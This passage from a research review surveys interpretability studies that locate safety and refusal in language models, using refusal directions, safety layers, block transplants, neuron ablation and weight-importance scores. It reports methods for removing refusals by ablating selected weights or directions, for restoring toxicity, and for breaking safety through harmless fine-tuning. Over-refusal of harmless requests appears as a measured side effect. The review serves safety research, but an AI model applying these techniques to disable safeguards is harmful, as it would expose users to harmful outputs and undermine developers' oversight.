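Comparisons of the pre-trained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed similar patterns. Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the differences between the versions do not come from safety training alone.

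### Toxic text bypassed, not erased

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, an older model with 24 layers, produce less toxic text. They trained a linear probe that distinguished toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy, then selected the 128 MLP neurons whose output directions were closest to the probe's direction. Several of these neurons made insults or swear words more likely. Subtracting the output direction of one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

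DPO on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208, and raised perplexity only from 21.7 to 23.3. Weight vectors throughout the model, including those of the toxic neurons, hardly changed, keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals. The toxic neurons still promoted the same words when active, but they were less active because earlier layers now shifted their inputs slightly away from those that trigger them.

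That shift was the sum of tiny contributions from many neurons, most of them inactive on the test prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a small negative value instead of zero, so it still subtracts a little of its output direction. DPO had moved most of these output directions opposite to the overall shift, so subtracting the changes added to the shift. Together, the contributions were enough to keep the toxic neurons inactive.

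Since the toxic neurons were still there, Lee and colleagues could restore toxicity to its original level by adjusting a few of them, without raising perplexity. DPO had therefore bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

Lower activations in toxic neurons explain only part of the improvement, though. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) changed only the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four models, setting their activations to their post-DPO values. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

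The rest of the effect came from small changes across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of them contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, for a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied the activations of all the neurons that contributed less, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model, and more than 100% in two. Some overshoot is expected because the copy leaves out the neurons that contributed more. The neurons' output directions again hardly changed, so Lee and colleagues' main conclusion still holds.

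### Refusal directions

Refusal also seems to depend heavily on a few directions in activation space. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction strongly controls refusal in each model they studied. Removing it from the activations suppresses refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

Later evidence suggests that there are several such directions. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, contrast Arditi and colleagues' result with a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, which found that refusal occupies cones in activation space. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few directions with no negative weights, and it contains many directions that control refusal.

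The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If refusal depends on several directions, removing just one may still suppress it, so finding one such direction does not show that it is the only one. The stretched cluster in Jain and colleagues' experiments also fits both findings, since one direction dominated it but more than a third of the spread lay in other directions.

A refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations, and many weights could contribute to it. Finding those weights requires other methods, and several researchers have started by looking at which layers matter.

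### Locating "safety layers"

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues use a two-stage method to identify a few consecutive middle layers that they consider crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones.

One experiment compares pairs of requests, either two normal ones or one normal and one malicious. At every layer, it measures the cosine similarity between the two requests' activations at the last token, which can draw on the whole request. In the early layers, both kinds of pair are about equally similar. In the middle layers, the normal and malicious requests become much less alike than two normal ones. The pre-trained versions of the models do not show this gap, which suggests that safety training produces it. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same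 gap in aligned models.

The second stage sets the boundaries more precisely, using a side effect of safety training. Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The researchers multiply the weights in a range of layers by a factor slightly above 1 and count how many harmless questions the model refuses. They then extend the range one layer at a time. The added layer probably contributes to safety if refusals increase, but if they decrease, it probably does not and has only diluted the effect of the others.

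Baek, in a set of slides on the study, lists the resulting ranges:

| Model | Safety layers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6–12 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6–14 |
| Gemma 2B (instruction-following version) | 6–11 |
| Phi-3 mini | 11–15 |

The range for Llama 2 7B Chat includes layers 8 to 14, which Liu and colleagues found most important for learning new tasks in the same model, so these layers may do more than detect harm. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) confirmed the similarity gap with ten datasets but could not reproduce the second stage, so the range's boundaries are also uncertain.

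### Transplanting blocks between models

Zong and colleagues tested layers more directly, by copying weights from a safety-trained model into one without that training. The two models must have the same architecture, so that every matrix in one has a counterpart in the other. If the second model then refuses requests it used to answer, the copied weights must be responsible.

The paper uses two pairs of models. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a 28-layer version of it with safety training on about 15,000 examples. The second pair is Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and a safety-trained model called saferlhf_ultra_sft. This pair is less well matched, because the paper describes the safety-trained model as a fine-tuned version of Llama's instruction-following model. If the base is the pre-trained Llama, the two also differ in instruction training.

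Harmful requests came from three benchmarks, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. From each, the researchers kept 30 requests that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered, and they checked all the hybrids' answers by hand. The table shows how many of the 30 each hybrid refused:

| Weights transplanted | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | RealSafe: SGXSTest | RealSafe: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
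|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights on every benchmark. In a larger test with 100 harmful requests on the RealSafe pair, the MLP weights transferred 61 refusals and the attention weights transferred 8. Most of the transferable refusal therefore lies in the MLP weights as a whole. But these models have roughly four to seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so a single MLP weight may be no more important than a single attention weight.

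In the larger test, the hybrid with all the MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, while the attention hybrid refused 2. These were all requests that RealSafe refused and its base model answered, so the counts don't measure how often either hybrid would refuse harmless requests in ordinary use.

To find out which MLP layers matter most, Zong and colleagues transplanted the MLP weights of four layers at a time. They number the layers from 0. These are the refusals out of 30 for the RealSafe pair:

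| Layers transplanted | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In the Llama pair, no single block produced more than two refusals. The researchers then built up hybrids by adding whichever block increased refusals most, and they added layers 8 to 11 first for both pairs on all three benchmarks. They conclude that refusal is concentrated in those layers.

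The margins are too small to give much confidence in that conclusion. Layers 8 to 11 led by a single request in four of the six comparisons and tied in the other two, where the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe answers. The models' outputs were also partly random, so a repeat could change the order. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, and the next best block produced 11. The 13 refusals are about a fifth of the number that all the MLP weights produced together, while an equal share would be a seventh.

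The results for half-networks don't consistently point to the middle layers either. Layers 8 to 11 are in the first half of both models. In the Llama pair, the first half transferred nearly all the refusals, but in the larger RealSafe test it transferred 24 refusals and the second half transferred 44.

The importance of a block also depends on which others are added with it, so a ranking of blocks tested one at a time can be misleading. For the RealSafe pair, refusals in the larger test rose from 13 with one MLP block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 when the researchers added the last. On SGXSTest, the Llama hybrid refused eight requests with six blocks and four with all eight.

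### Recognising harm and acting on it

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm, and this recognition has to affect its answer. The similarity gap in the middle layers is evidence that the model recognises harm, but it does not show where the model turns that recognition into refusal. Pre-trained models lack this gap but may still recognise harm, because a difference along one direction can carry that information while barely changing the overall similarity of two activations.

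Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the route from recognition to refusal. After they gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training, the attack success rate was zero. Brief fine-tuning on harmless examples raised it to between 60% and 86%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3 to 16 points. The attack success rate still exceeded 50% when they chose harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, so gradient conflict cannot fully explain the increase.

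The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to show which words each layer already favours. In the safety-trained model, words that begin a refusal overtook words that begin a helpful answer near the output. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores of the refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of the helpful words rose earlier and further. Some information that favours refusal had therefore survived, although it no longer determined the answer.

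Guo and colleagues place the damage in the final layers. They copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over helpful ones. But the model converts that activation almost directly into word scores, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

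Their other evidence for the final layers is how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights. Safety training had reduced this sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. After harmless fine-tuning, it rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output matrix, while the sensitivity for answers to science questions rose by a factor of 1.2. This rise may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause, because the researchers measured how strongly training on a fixed refusal would push the weights, and that push is weaker when the model already refuses. Restoring the safety-trained weights in the last layers alone would be a better test of whether changes there cause the lost refusals.

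The evidence that safety behaviour is easy to recover is stronger. After the brief fine-tuning, training on ten safety examples was enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero. This resembles the quick relearning in the wrapper experiments, and suggests that the model did not have to learn to refuse from scratch. Starting the answer with an apology also lowered the attack success rate without further training, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with less.

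Guo and colleagues take the effect of the apology as a sign that the model still recognises harmful requests, since a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety. But the apology might make the model refuse almost any request. If the model still answered harmless requests that began with the same apology, that would show it was using what it recognised about the request.

The distinction also separates two ways safety training can fail. In Jain and colleagues' jailbreaks, the model represented the unsafe request much like a safe one, so the safety update had little effect on it. After harmless fine-tuning, a plainly worded unsafe request can still produce a refusal signal, but a stronger tendency to answer overrides it. Strengthening the route to refusal may therefore help against harmless fine-tuning but do little against jailbreaks that the model fails to recognise.

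## Scoring weights, neurons and directions for their part in safety

Transplanting blocks of layers narrows down where refusal lies, but four layers of a seven-billion-parameter model still contain hundreds of millions of weights. Researchers therefore score individual weights, neurons or directions for their contribution to safe behaviour, then test the effect of removing or training those with the highest scores. Several of these studies conclude that refusal depends on a few per cent of the model or less, though they do not all find it in the same place.

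### The common procedure

Most studies follow roughly the same steps. The researchers collect two small calibration sets, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They calculate how important each weight is for each set and select the weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. Then they change those weights and measure both refusals and general ability.

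Discarding the shared weights matters because refusing also requires general abilities, such as interpreting the request and writing a grammatical reply. A weight that helps with grammar will therefore score highly on refusals, as it would on almost any text.

The final step is either ablation or selective training. In ablation, researchers set the selected weights to zero. If refusals disappear, those weights were necessary for refusal in that model, though they may be only one part of the mechanism behind it. In selective training, researchers train only the selected weights and freeze the rest. If the model learns to refuse, changing those weights was sufficient, but ordinary safety training may rely on different ones, and other weights might have worked at least as well. Both tests therefore need a control with the same number of randomly chosen weights.

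### Three importance scores

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* borrows two scores from research on pruning, which shrinks models by deleting weights they can do without, and adds a third for directions. (The paper calls single weights "neurons".)

The first score, SNIP, multiplies each weight by its gradient:

$$I_{ij}=\text{average over examples of }\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

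$L$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives the example's answer a high probability. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Zeroing a weight of 0.5 moves it by 0.5, so with a gradient of 0.04 the loss should change by about 0.02. This estimate assumes the gradient stays constant, so it can be wrong when the weight is large or when many weights are zeroed together. SNIP takes the absolute value before averaging over examples, so a weight that helps with some examples and hurts with others still counts as important.

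Wanda needs no gradient:

$$I_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values that reach the matrix's $j$-th input while the model processes the answers, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A weight of 0.5 with $\|X_j\|_2 = 6$ scores 3, more than a weight of 2 with $\|X_j\|_2 = 1$. Wanda estimates how much removing the weight would change the matrix's output, while SNIP estimates the effect on the final answer.

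ActSVD scores directions instead of single weights. It collects all the activations $X$ that enter a matrix $W$ during the answers and applies singular value decomposition to the outputs $WX$, not to $W$ itself. If the columns of $U$ are the $r$ strongest output directions, then

$$\hat W = UU^\top W$$

is the rank-$r$ matrix that best reproduces the original outputs on those examples. An ordinary decomposition of $W$ would also count directions along which the matrix could act strongly but which refusals never use. ActSVD gives those little or no importance.

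### Separating safety from utility

Suppose a matrix has two rows of three weights, with these invented scores:

$$\text{Safety}=\begin{pmatrix}9&6&1\\8&2&5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{Utility}=\begin{pmatrix}8&1&3\\2&1&7\end{pmatrix}$$

The paper ranks weights within each row, so that it compares only weights that feed the same output. Say we take the two highest safety scores in each row, which are 9 and 6 in the first and 8 and 5 in the second. We also take the highest utility score in each row, which belongs to the first weight in the top row and the third weight in the bottom row. The set difference keeps the weights that are in the safety selection but not in the utility selection:

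$$\begin{pmatrix}\cdot&\text{selected}&\cdot\\\text{selected}&\cdot&\cdot\end{pmatrix}$$

Ablation would zero only these two weights. The weight with the highest safety score, 9, stays in place because it also matters for ordinary tasks. If we had protected two utility weights per row instead of one, only the weight in the top row would still be selected. The size of a "safety-critical" set therefore depends partly on the two cut-offs researchers choose.

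Directions need a different kind of subtraction, called orthogonal projection. Let $\Pi^s$ be the projection onto the output directions that matter most for safety, and $\Pi^u$ the projection onto those that matter most for utility. The part to remove is

$$\Delta W=(I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s W$$

This takes the part of $W$'s output that lies along the safety directions, then removes whatever part of that lies along the utility directions. Suppose each output has two numbers, refusals mostly lie along (0.6, 0.8), and ordinary answers lie along (1, 0). The refusal output (3, 4) lies entirely along the safety direction. Removing its utility part leaves (0, 4), and subtracting that from the original output gives (3, 0).

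The method also changes ordinary outputs somewhat. By the same calculation, (2, 0) becomes (2, −0.96). The part along the utility direction is unchanged, but the output gains a new component because the safety and utility directions are not at right angles. The more these directions overlap, the less cleanly the method can separate them.

### What ablation did to Llama 2

The paper tested these methods on the chat versions of Llama 2, open models from 2023 that newer ones have since replaced. After separation, ablating less than 3% of the weights in the seven-billion-parameter model removed most refusals. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. Removing about 2.5% of the directions in each matrix also removed most refusals. Without separation, ablating the weights with the highest safety scores ended refusals but also lowered accuracy to about 0.35,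 and removing just the top safety direction lowered it to 0.38.

Random guessing would average 0.375 on the six tests, since three offer two possible answers and three offer four. A model at 0.35 has therefore lost practically everything the tests measure, and its failure to refuse is no evidence about safety. Ablating single weights lowered accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51, which looks like a small drop but removes about a third of the model's margin over guessing.

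Removing directions preserved more ability. The best combinations kept the smaller model's accuracy between 0.57 and 0.59, although about a third of refusals remained in ordinary use. The trade-off was worse for the 13-billion-parameter model. In the paper's best results for it, more than half of the refusals remained whenever accuracy stayed at 0.60 or above.

The reverse experiment, which removed the weights with the lowest safety scores, also supports the scores. It left the smaller model's accuracy roughly stable and made the model slightly harder to jailbreak, whereas removing a random 10% of weights pushed accuracy below 0.5 and weakened refusals. The larger model gave mixed results, with a small improvement when the weights were chosen with SNIP and a deterioration when they were chosen with Wanda.

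The researchers also got similar results whether they calculated safety scores from complete refusals or only from their opening words. The method may therefore mainly find the weights that help a model begin a refusal. That would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that an apology at the start of an answer restores many lost refusals.

The weights and directions that mattered most for safety overlapped less with those that mattered most for utility in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices. Safety should therefore be easier to separate from utility in the MLP blocks. These blocks also transferred most of the refusals in Zong and colleagues' transplants.

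As an alternative to scoring, the researchers looked for the parts of the smaller model that recognise harm by training a linear probe on each of its 1,024 attention heads. Probes on about half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, and the least accurate probe reached 78%. But removing the heads with the most accurate probes eliminated fewer refusals than using the set difference did, for the same loss in the model's accuracy. If half the heads contain information about harm, finding it in one of them reveals little about which heads the model uses to refuse.

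### Safety neurons

Some researchers score whole neurons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, zero one neuron at a time and measure how far the layer's output moves:

$$\|h_{\setminus N}(x)-h(x)\|_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the layer's output for a harmful request $x$, and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is its output without neuron $N$. A neuron is a safety neuron if the difference exceeds a threshold for every harmful request in the calibration set. Unlike SNIP, this score needs no example answers.

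It also makes no comparison with harmless requests. *SafeSeek* (2026), a later paper on locating safety circuits, describes these neurons as dormant on harmless requests, but the original definition uses only harmful ones. One might therefore expect the score to pick neurons that matter for any text, so that ablating them would ruin the model. Zhao and colleagues ablated about 0.5% of the neurons in three chat models, and it did not. These are averages over the three:

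| | Attack success rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 20.0% | 52.8% |
| Random neurons ablated | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Safety neurons ablated | 85.5% | 50.9% |

This is better evidence of necessity than the Llama 2 results for single weights, because the experiment included a random control and the model lost only two points in ability. But the neurons are not used only for safety. Zhao and colleagues applied the same score to Wikipedia articles to find neurons that the model needs for text in general. These overlapped so much with the safety neurons that too few safety neurons remained outside the overlap for one of their later experiments to work fully. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with a different score. Adjusting safety neurons alone seriously degraded the model, so the researchers removed any neurons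 that the model also needed for harmless requests.

In Llama 2 7B Chat, 77% of Zhao and colleagues' safety neurons were in the attention blocks. This large share may partly be due to the scoring method. To save time, the researchers scored attention neurons by their effect on which tokens the model attends to, and MLP neurons by their effect on the block's output. The two scores have different scales, so they are hard to compare fairly. In two of the three models, ablating the safety neurons in the first third of the layers was enough to break down refusal almost completely. The other model required ablating those in the first half.

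The safety neurons also depended on the language of the request. Among English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, the overlap between two languages' safety neurons was usually below 30%. This may help explain why safety training in English often protects a model less well in other languages.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, instead tested whether a small set of neurons is enough to produce safety behaviour. They trained three models to follow instructions, then gave them safety training with DPO. They compared each MLP neuron's activations on the same text before and after safety training, and chose the 20,000 neurons in each model that differed most, 3% to 6% of the total. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those of the safety-trained version at every token as the version without safety training wrote its answers.

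The paper reports recovering over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance, as scored by a separate model that rates how harmful an answer is. The recovery was between 67% and 104% of the improvement that DPO had made, depending on the model and benchmark. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect.

This shows that a few per cent of neurons can transmit the safe behaviour, but not that they produce it alone. The copied activations came from a complete run of the safety-trained model, so they may contain the results of computation elsewhere in the network. The experiment also provides no evidence about attention neurons, because the safety training could only rescale activations in the MLP blocks.

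Chen and colleagues ran the same search for helpfulness and found many of the same neurons. Setting these shared neurons to their activations from helpfulness training made the models less safe, and setting them to their activations from safety training made the models less helpful. The set difference discards any neuron that serves both purposes at different levels of activation, however much refusal depends on it. So even if only a small set of weights serves safety alone, safety may depend on a much larger set.

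### Expected Safety Impact

SNIP estimates what happens when a weight goes to zero, but fine-tuning rarely moves weights that far. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, propose a score based on how far a weight is likely to move, which they call Expected Safety Impact (ESI):

$$\text{ESI}(\theta_i)=\left|\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

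$S$ is the average safety of the model's own answers to harmful requests, and $\sigma(\theta_i)$ is a standard deviation used as a proxy for the likely size of the weight's change. A weight has only one value in a given model, so $\sigma$ presumably measures the spread of nearby weights, such as those in the same matrix.

ESI differs from SNIP most clearly on small weights. If two weights in one matrix are 0.1 and 0.001 and have the same gradient, SNIP scores the first a hundred times higher, because zeroing the second would hardly change anything. ESI would score them equally if they have the same $\sigma$, because training could move either by a similar amount.

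The other difference is that SNIP computes its gradient from the probability of a refusal written in advance, whereas ESI uses the probability that a second model, the judge, assigns to the answer being safe. The model writes that answer by choosing one token at a time, and a choice between tokens has no gradient. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each chosen token with a mixture of all the possible tokens, strongly favouring one. The mixture changes smoothly with the model's weights, so they can calculate how each weight affects the judge's assessment. If the judge and the model use different vocabularies, they match the tokens the two have in common.

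To test the score, the researchers added random noise to the top 1% of weights and compared this with other ways of choosing 1%. These are average attack success rates for seven safety-trained models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Weights disturbed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 13.8% |
| Random 1% | 14.3% |
| Top 1%, Zhao and colleagues' neuron score | 23.0% |
| Top 1%, Wanda | 26.6% |
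| Top 1%, SNIP | 29.1% |
| Top 1%, ESI | 46.1% |

ESI did best for every model. However, the test suits ESI because adding noise changes weights by moderate amounts. ESI is meant to estimate the effect of such changes, while SNIP and Wanda estimate the effect of removing weights. The comparison also uses every score without the step that separates safety from utility.

Qi and colleagues do not report the model's general ability after adding the noise. They count an answer as a success only if it fully carries out the harmful request, so gibberish from a damaged model would not count. Zhao and colleagues looked for keywords in the answers instead, which may be one reason the neurons they identified had a much larger effect in their own tests.

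In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the high-scoring weights were concentrated in the middle layers, especially in the attention blocks' value matrices. Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. In these models, the high-scoring weights were mostly in the experts of the later layers.

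For dense models, this result agrees with the "safety layers" that Li, Yao and colleagues found in the middle of the network, but not with the early layers that Zhao and colleagues identified. Both findings could be right, because the scores measure different things. An early neuron may be necessary for the model to interpret a harmful request, even if small changes to a middle-layer value matrix alter the answer more efficiently.

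### Training only the selected weights

Qi and colleagues first use ESI to make models safer. Their method, Safety Enhancement Tuning, trains only the top 1% of weights by ESI on examples of safe answers. They applied it for 100 steps to three base models, using two safety datasets, and compared it with training a random 1% of weights and with training all the weights. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreaks.

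| Weights trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 69.1% |
| Random 1% | 47.2% | 60.2% |
| Top 1% by ESI | 8.6% | 17.5% |
| All | 7.3% | 16.1% |

Training only the selected weights gave nearly the full benefit of training the whole model, while training random ones gave little. The paper's figures for what appears to be the same comparison differ by a few points from one place to another, but the gap between selected and random weights is far larger. Training the whole model lowered scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming, while training only the selected weights left those scores almost unchanged.

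This is good evidence that changing 1% of the weights is sufficient, and that it matters which 1%. It is weaker evidence that changing other weights would not be sufficient. The random weights had the same short training at the same learning rate, and might have caught up with more or larger steps. The RL experiments described earlier also gave conflicting results about how well random subsets work. The researchers did not test whether the trained models had begun to refuse harmless requests, which is a risk when the safety examples are mostly refusals.

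Zhao and colleagues trained their safety neurons in a similar way, using 50 examples of refusals. The average attack success rate, including under several kinds of jailbreak, fell from 76.6% to 3.2% in three chat models and from 99.6% to 10.9% in three base models, and general ability did not decline. They did not train random neurons for comparison. When they trained a base model for ten passes through the data instead of one, its attack success rate was zero, but so was its score for general ability.

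In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) select MLP neurons by training a linear probe in each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then keeping the neurons to which the probe gives unusually high positive weight. They group neurons that respond to similar requests and train one shared update for each group, using both refusals and helpful answers. This requires an average of only 0.4 million trainable parameters per model.

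Across ten language models, NeST lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 44.5% to 1.1%. Training every weight lowered it to 1.0%, and rank-1 LoRA adapters lowered it to 7.6%. The methods were closer under a different judge model, with the rate falling from 17.0% to 3.9% for NeST, 3.2% for full training and 4.4% for LoRA.

Probes can work here despite being a poor guide to refusal in Llama 2, because the two experiments require different things of the selected parts. Ablating a head ends refusals only if the model already uses that head to refuse. A neuron that merely responds to harm can still be useful in training, because the update can make the model refuse when that neuron responds. NeST therefore shows that training these neurons is enough to teach refusal, but leaves open whether the original model relied on them.

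The result does not show that the selected neurons are a better choice than others, because Behrouzi and colleagues report no control with random neurons. This control is especially important at this scale, since TinyLoRA can improve a model's mathematics by training far fewer numbers in partly random directions. Their results also suggest that strict selection is not essential. Attack success fell to 0.5% with a looser threshold that admitted more neurons, but only to 3.7% with a stricter one.

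NeST also reduced the models' average accuracy, from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K, from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC (a set of science questions), and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. The models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless questions, but these came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. Harmless questions with alarming words would be a harder test.

Behrouzi and colleagues also tried Zhao and colleagues' method, with a very different result from the original. Average attack success rose from 44.5% to 50.4%, although it fell somewhat on a second set of jailbreaks and with the other judge. Qi and colleagues' results were in between, with the method roughly halving attack success on HarmBench, from 56.2% to 28.6%. The three papers used different models, safety examples and attacks, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The original success does not, however, carry over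 reliably to other settings.

A selection made on an original model can be reused after further fine-tuning. Behrouzi and colleagues took ten models that other developers had adapted to subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. Attacks on these models succeeded 53.8% of the time on average. Training new updates for the neurons and groups already selected in the original models lowered the rate to 0.8%. This saves developers from repeating the search, but again there was no comparison with a random selection, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

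### Steering later training away from safety weights

The scores can also guide fine-tuning that has nothing to do with safety. Qi and colleagues' second method, Safety Preserving Adaptation, trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI. By definition, the model's safety is least sensitive to likely changes in these weights. They fine-tuned three chat models on news classification, medical questions and school maths, and compared the results with training a random 10%:

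| Average over nine runs | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | GSM8K accuracy (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20.0% | 41.5% | 72.9% |
| Random 10% trained | 30.1% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Lowest-scoring 10% trained | 20.8% | 43.4% | 79.7% |

Both selections learned the maths task equally well, but only the random one substantially weakened safety. Since both froze 90% of the weights, the difference in safety must come from which weights were left free. The table does not show whether freezing weights hurts performance compared with ordinary fine-tuning, because it includes no run on these tasks with all the weights free.

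Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent the damage. Before fine-tuning two chat models on maths, they gave the models extra safety training that changed only the safety neurons not also used for general text, because they expected later training to disturb these neurons less. Without this preparation, fine-tuning raised attack success to 41% in Llama 2 and 79% in Mistral. With it, the rates were 26% and 41%. Extra training in all the safety neurons helped much less, giving rates of 38% and 72%, which supports the idea that the overlap with general abilities makes safety fragile.

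The protection was only partial, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the shortage of safety neurons outside the overlap. Safety Preserving Adaptation avoids this problem because it needs only a set of weights that safety hardly depends on, not a set that serves safety alone. The method also freezes far more than the few per cent identified in the ablation studies. By contrast, freezing only the top-scoring weights did little to protect Llama 2 in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*.

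## Whether a distinct safety region exists

Different scoring methods locate the parts needed for refusal in different places in the network. If safety had its own region, a method should find roughly the same region whichever harmful requests it starts from, and changing that region should affect safety much more than other abilities. Researchers have tested both predictions, and the evidence for a distinct region is weaker than the ablation results alone suggest.

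### Ten datasets, ten selections

Li and colleagues, who could not reproduce the boundaries of the "safety layers", propose three criteria for a safety region. Reliability means changing the region changes how safely the model behaves. Locality means changing it does not affect the model's other abilities. Convergent identifiability means a method finds the same region whichever set of harmful requests it uses, even if the sets cover different kinds of harm. Most earlier studies checked the first two criteria to some extent, but not the third.

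To test the third, they took four published methods: SNIP and Wanda (which they count as one), Zhao and colleagues' safety neurons, the safety layers, and a method called NLSR. NLSR trains a LoRA adapter to make a model safer, exaggerates the adapter's effect, and selects the largest entries in its two matrices. For each method that scores parts of the model, Li and colleagues used the original paper's dataset and drew nine more of the same size from a public collection of harmful requests. They then divided the number of weights or neurons in all ten selections by the number in at least one:

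| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten selections | Overlap after removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries of a LoRA adapter | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover three or four models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs. The overlap of 0.01 comes from NLSR on Mistral 7B; NLSR's overlap on the other two models was 0.39 and 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods find patterns specific to a dataset rather than a universal safety mechanism.

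### What chance would produce

An overlap of 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing what random selections would give. If two random selections each contain a share $q$ of the weights, a share $q^2$ will be in both and $2q-q^2$ in at least one. Their expected overlap is therefore about

$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2}=\frac{q}{2-q}$$

For selections of 1%, this is 0.005. For ten random selections, it is

$$\frac{q^{10}}{1-(1-q)^{10}}$$

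which is about $10^{-19}$ when $q$ is 1%. Even in a model with seven billion weights, we would not expect a single weight to appear in all ten. SNIP's actual overlap at this cut-off was 0.29 in Llama 2 7B Chat. NLSR's 0.01 is also far above chance, since ten random selections of 20% would overlap by about 0.0000001.

The overlap across ten selections also understates how much of each selection is shared. Suppose each selection contains 100 weights, of which 80 appear in all ten selections and 20 appear in no other. The ten selections then contain 80 shared weights and 200 others, so the overlap is 80 divided by 280, or 0.29. SNIP's result could therefore mean that anywhere from about 31% to 80% of each selection appears in all ten, depending on how the other weights are distributed. Even at the low end, the selections have a lot in common, though they are not identical.

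Some of this agreement probably has nothing to do with safety. Wanda's score includes the size of the weight, which doesn't depend on the dataset, so a large weight will tend to score highly on both harmful requests and cookery questions. This may be why Wanda's selections agree more than SNIP's, which also depend on the gradient. A better baseline than random selection would be the overlap between selections made from ten sets of ordinary text.

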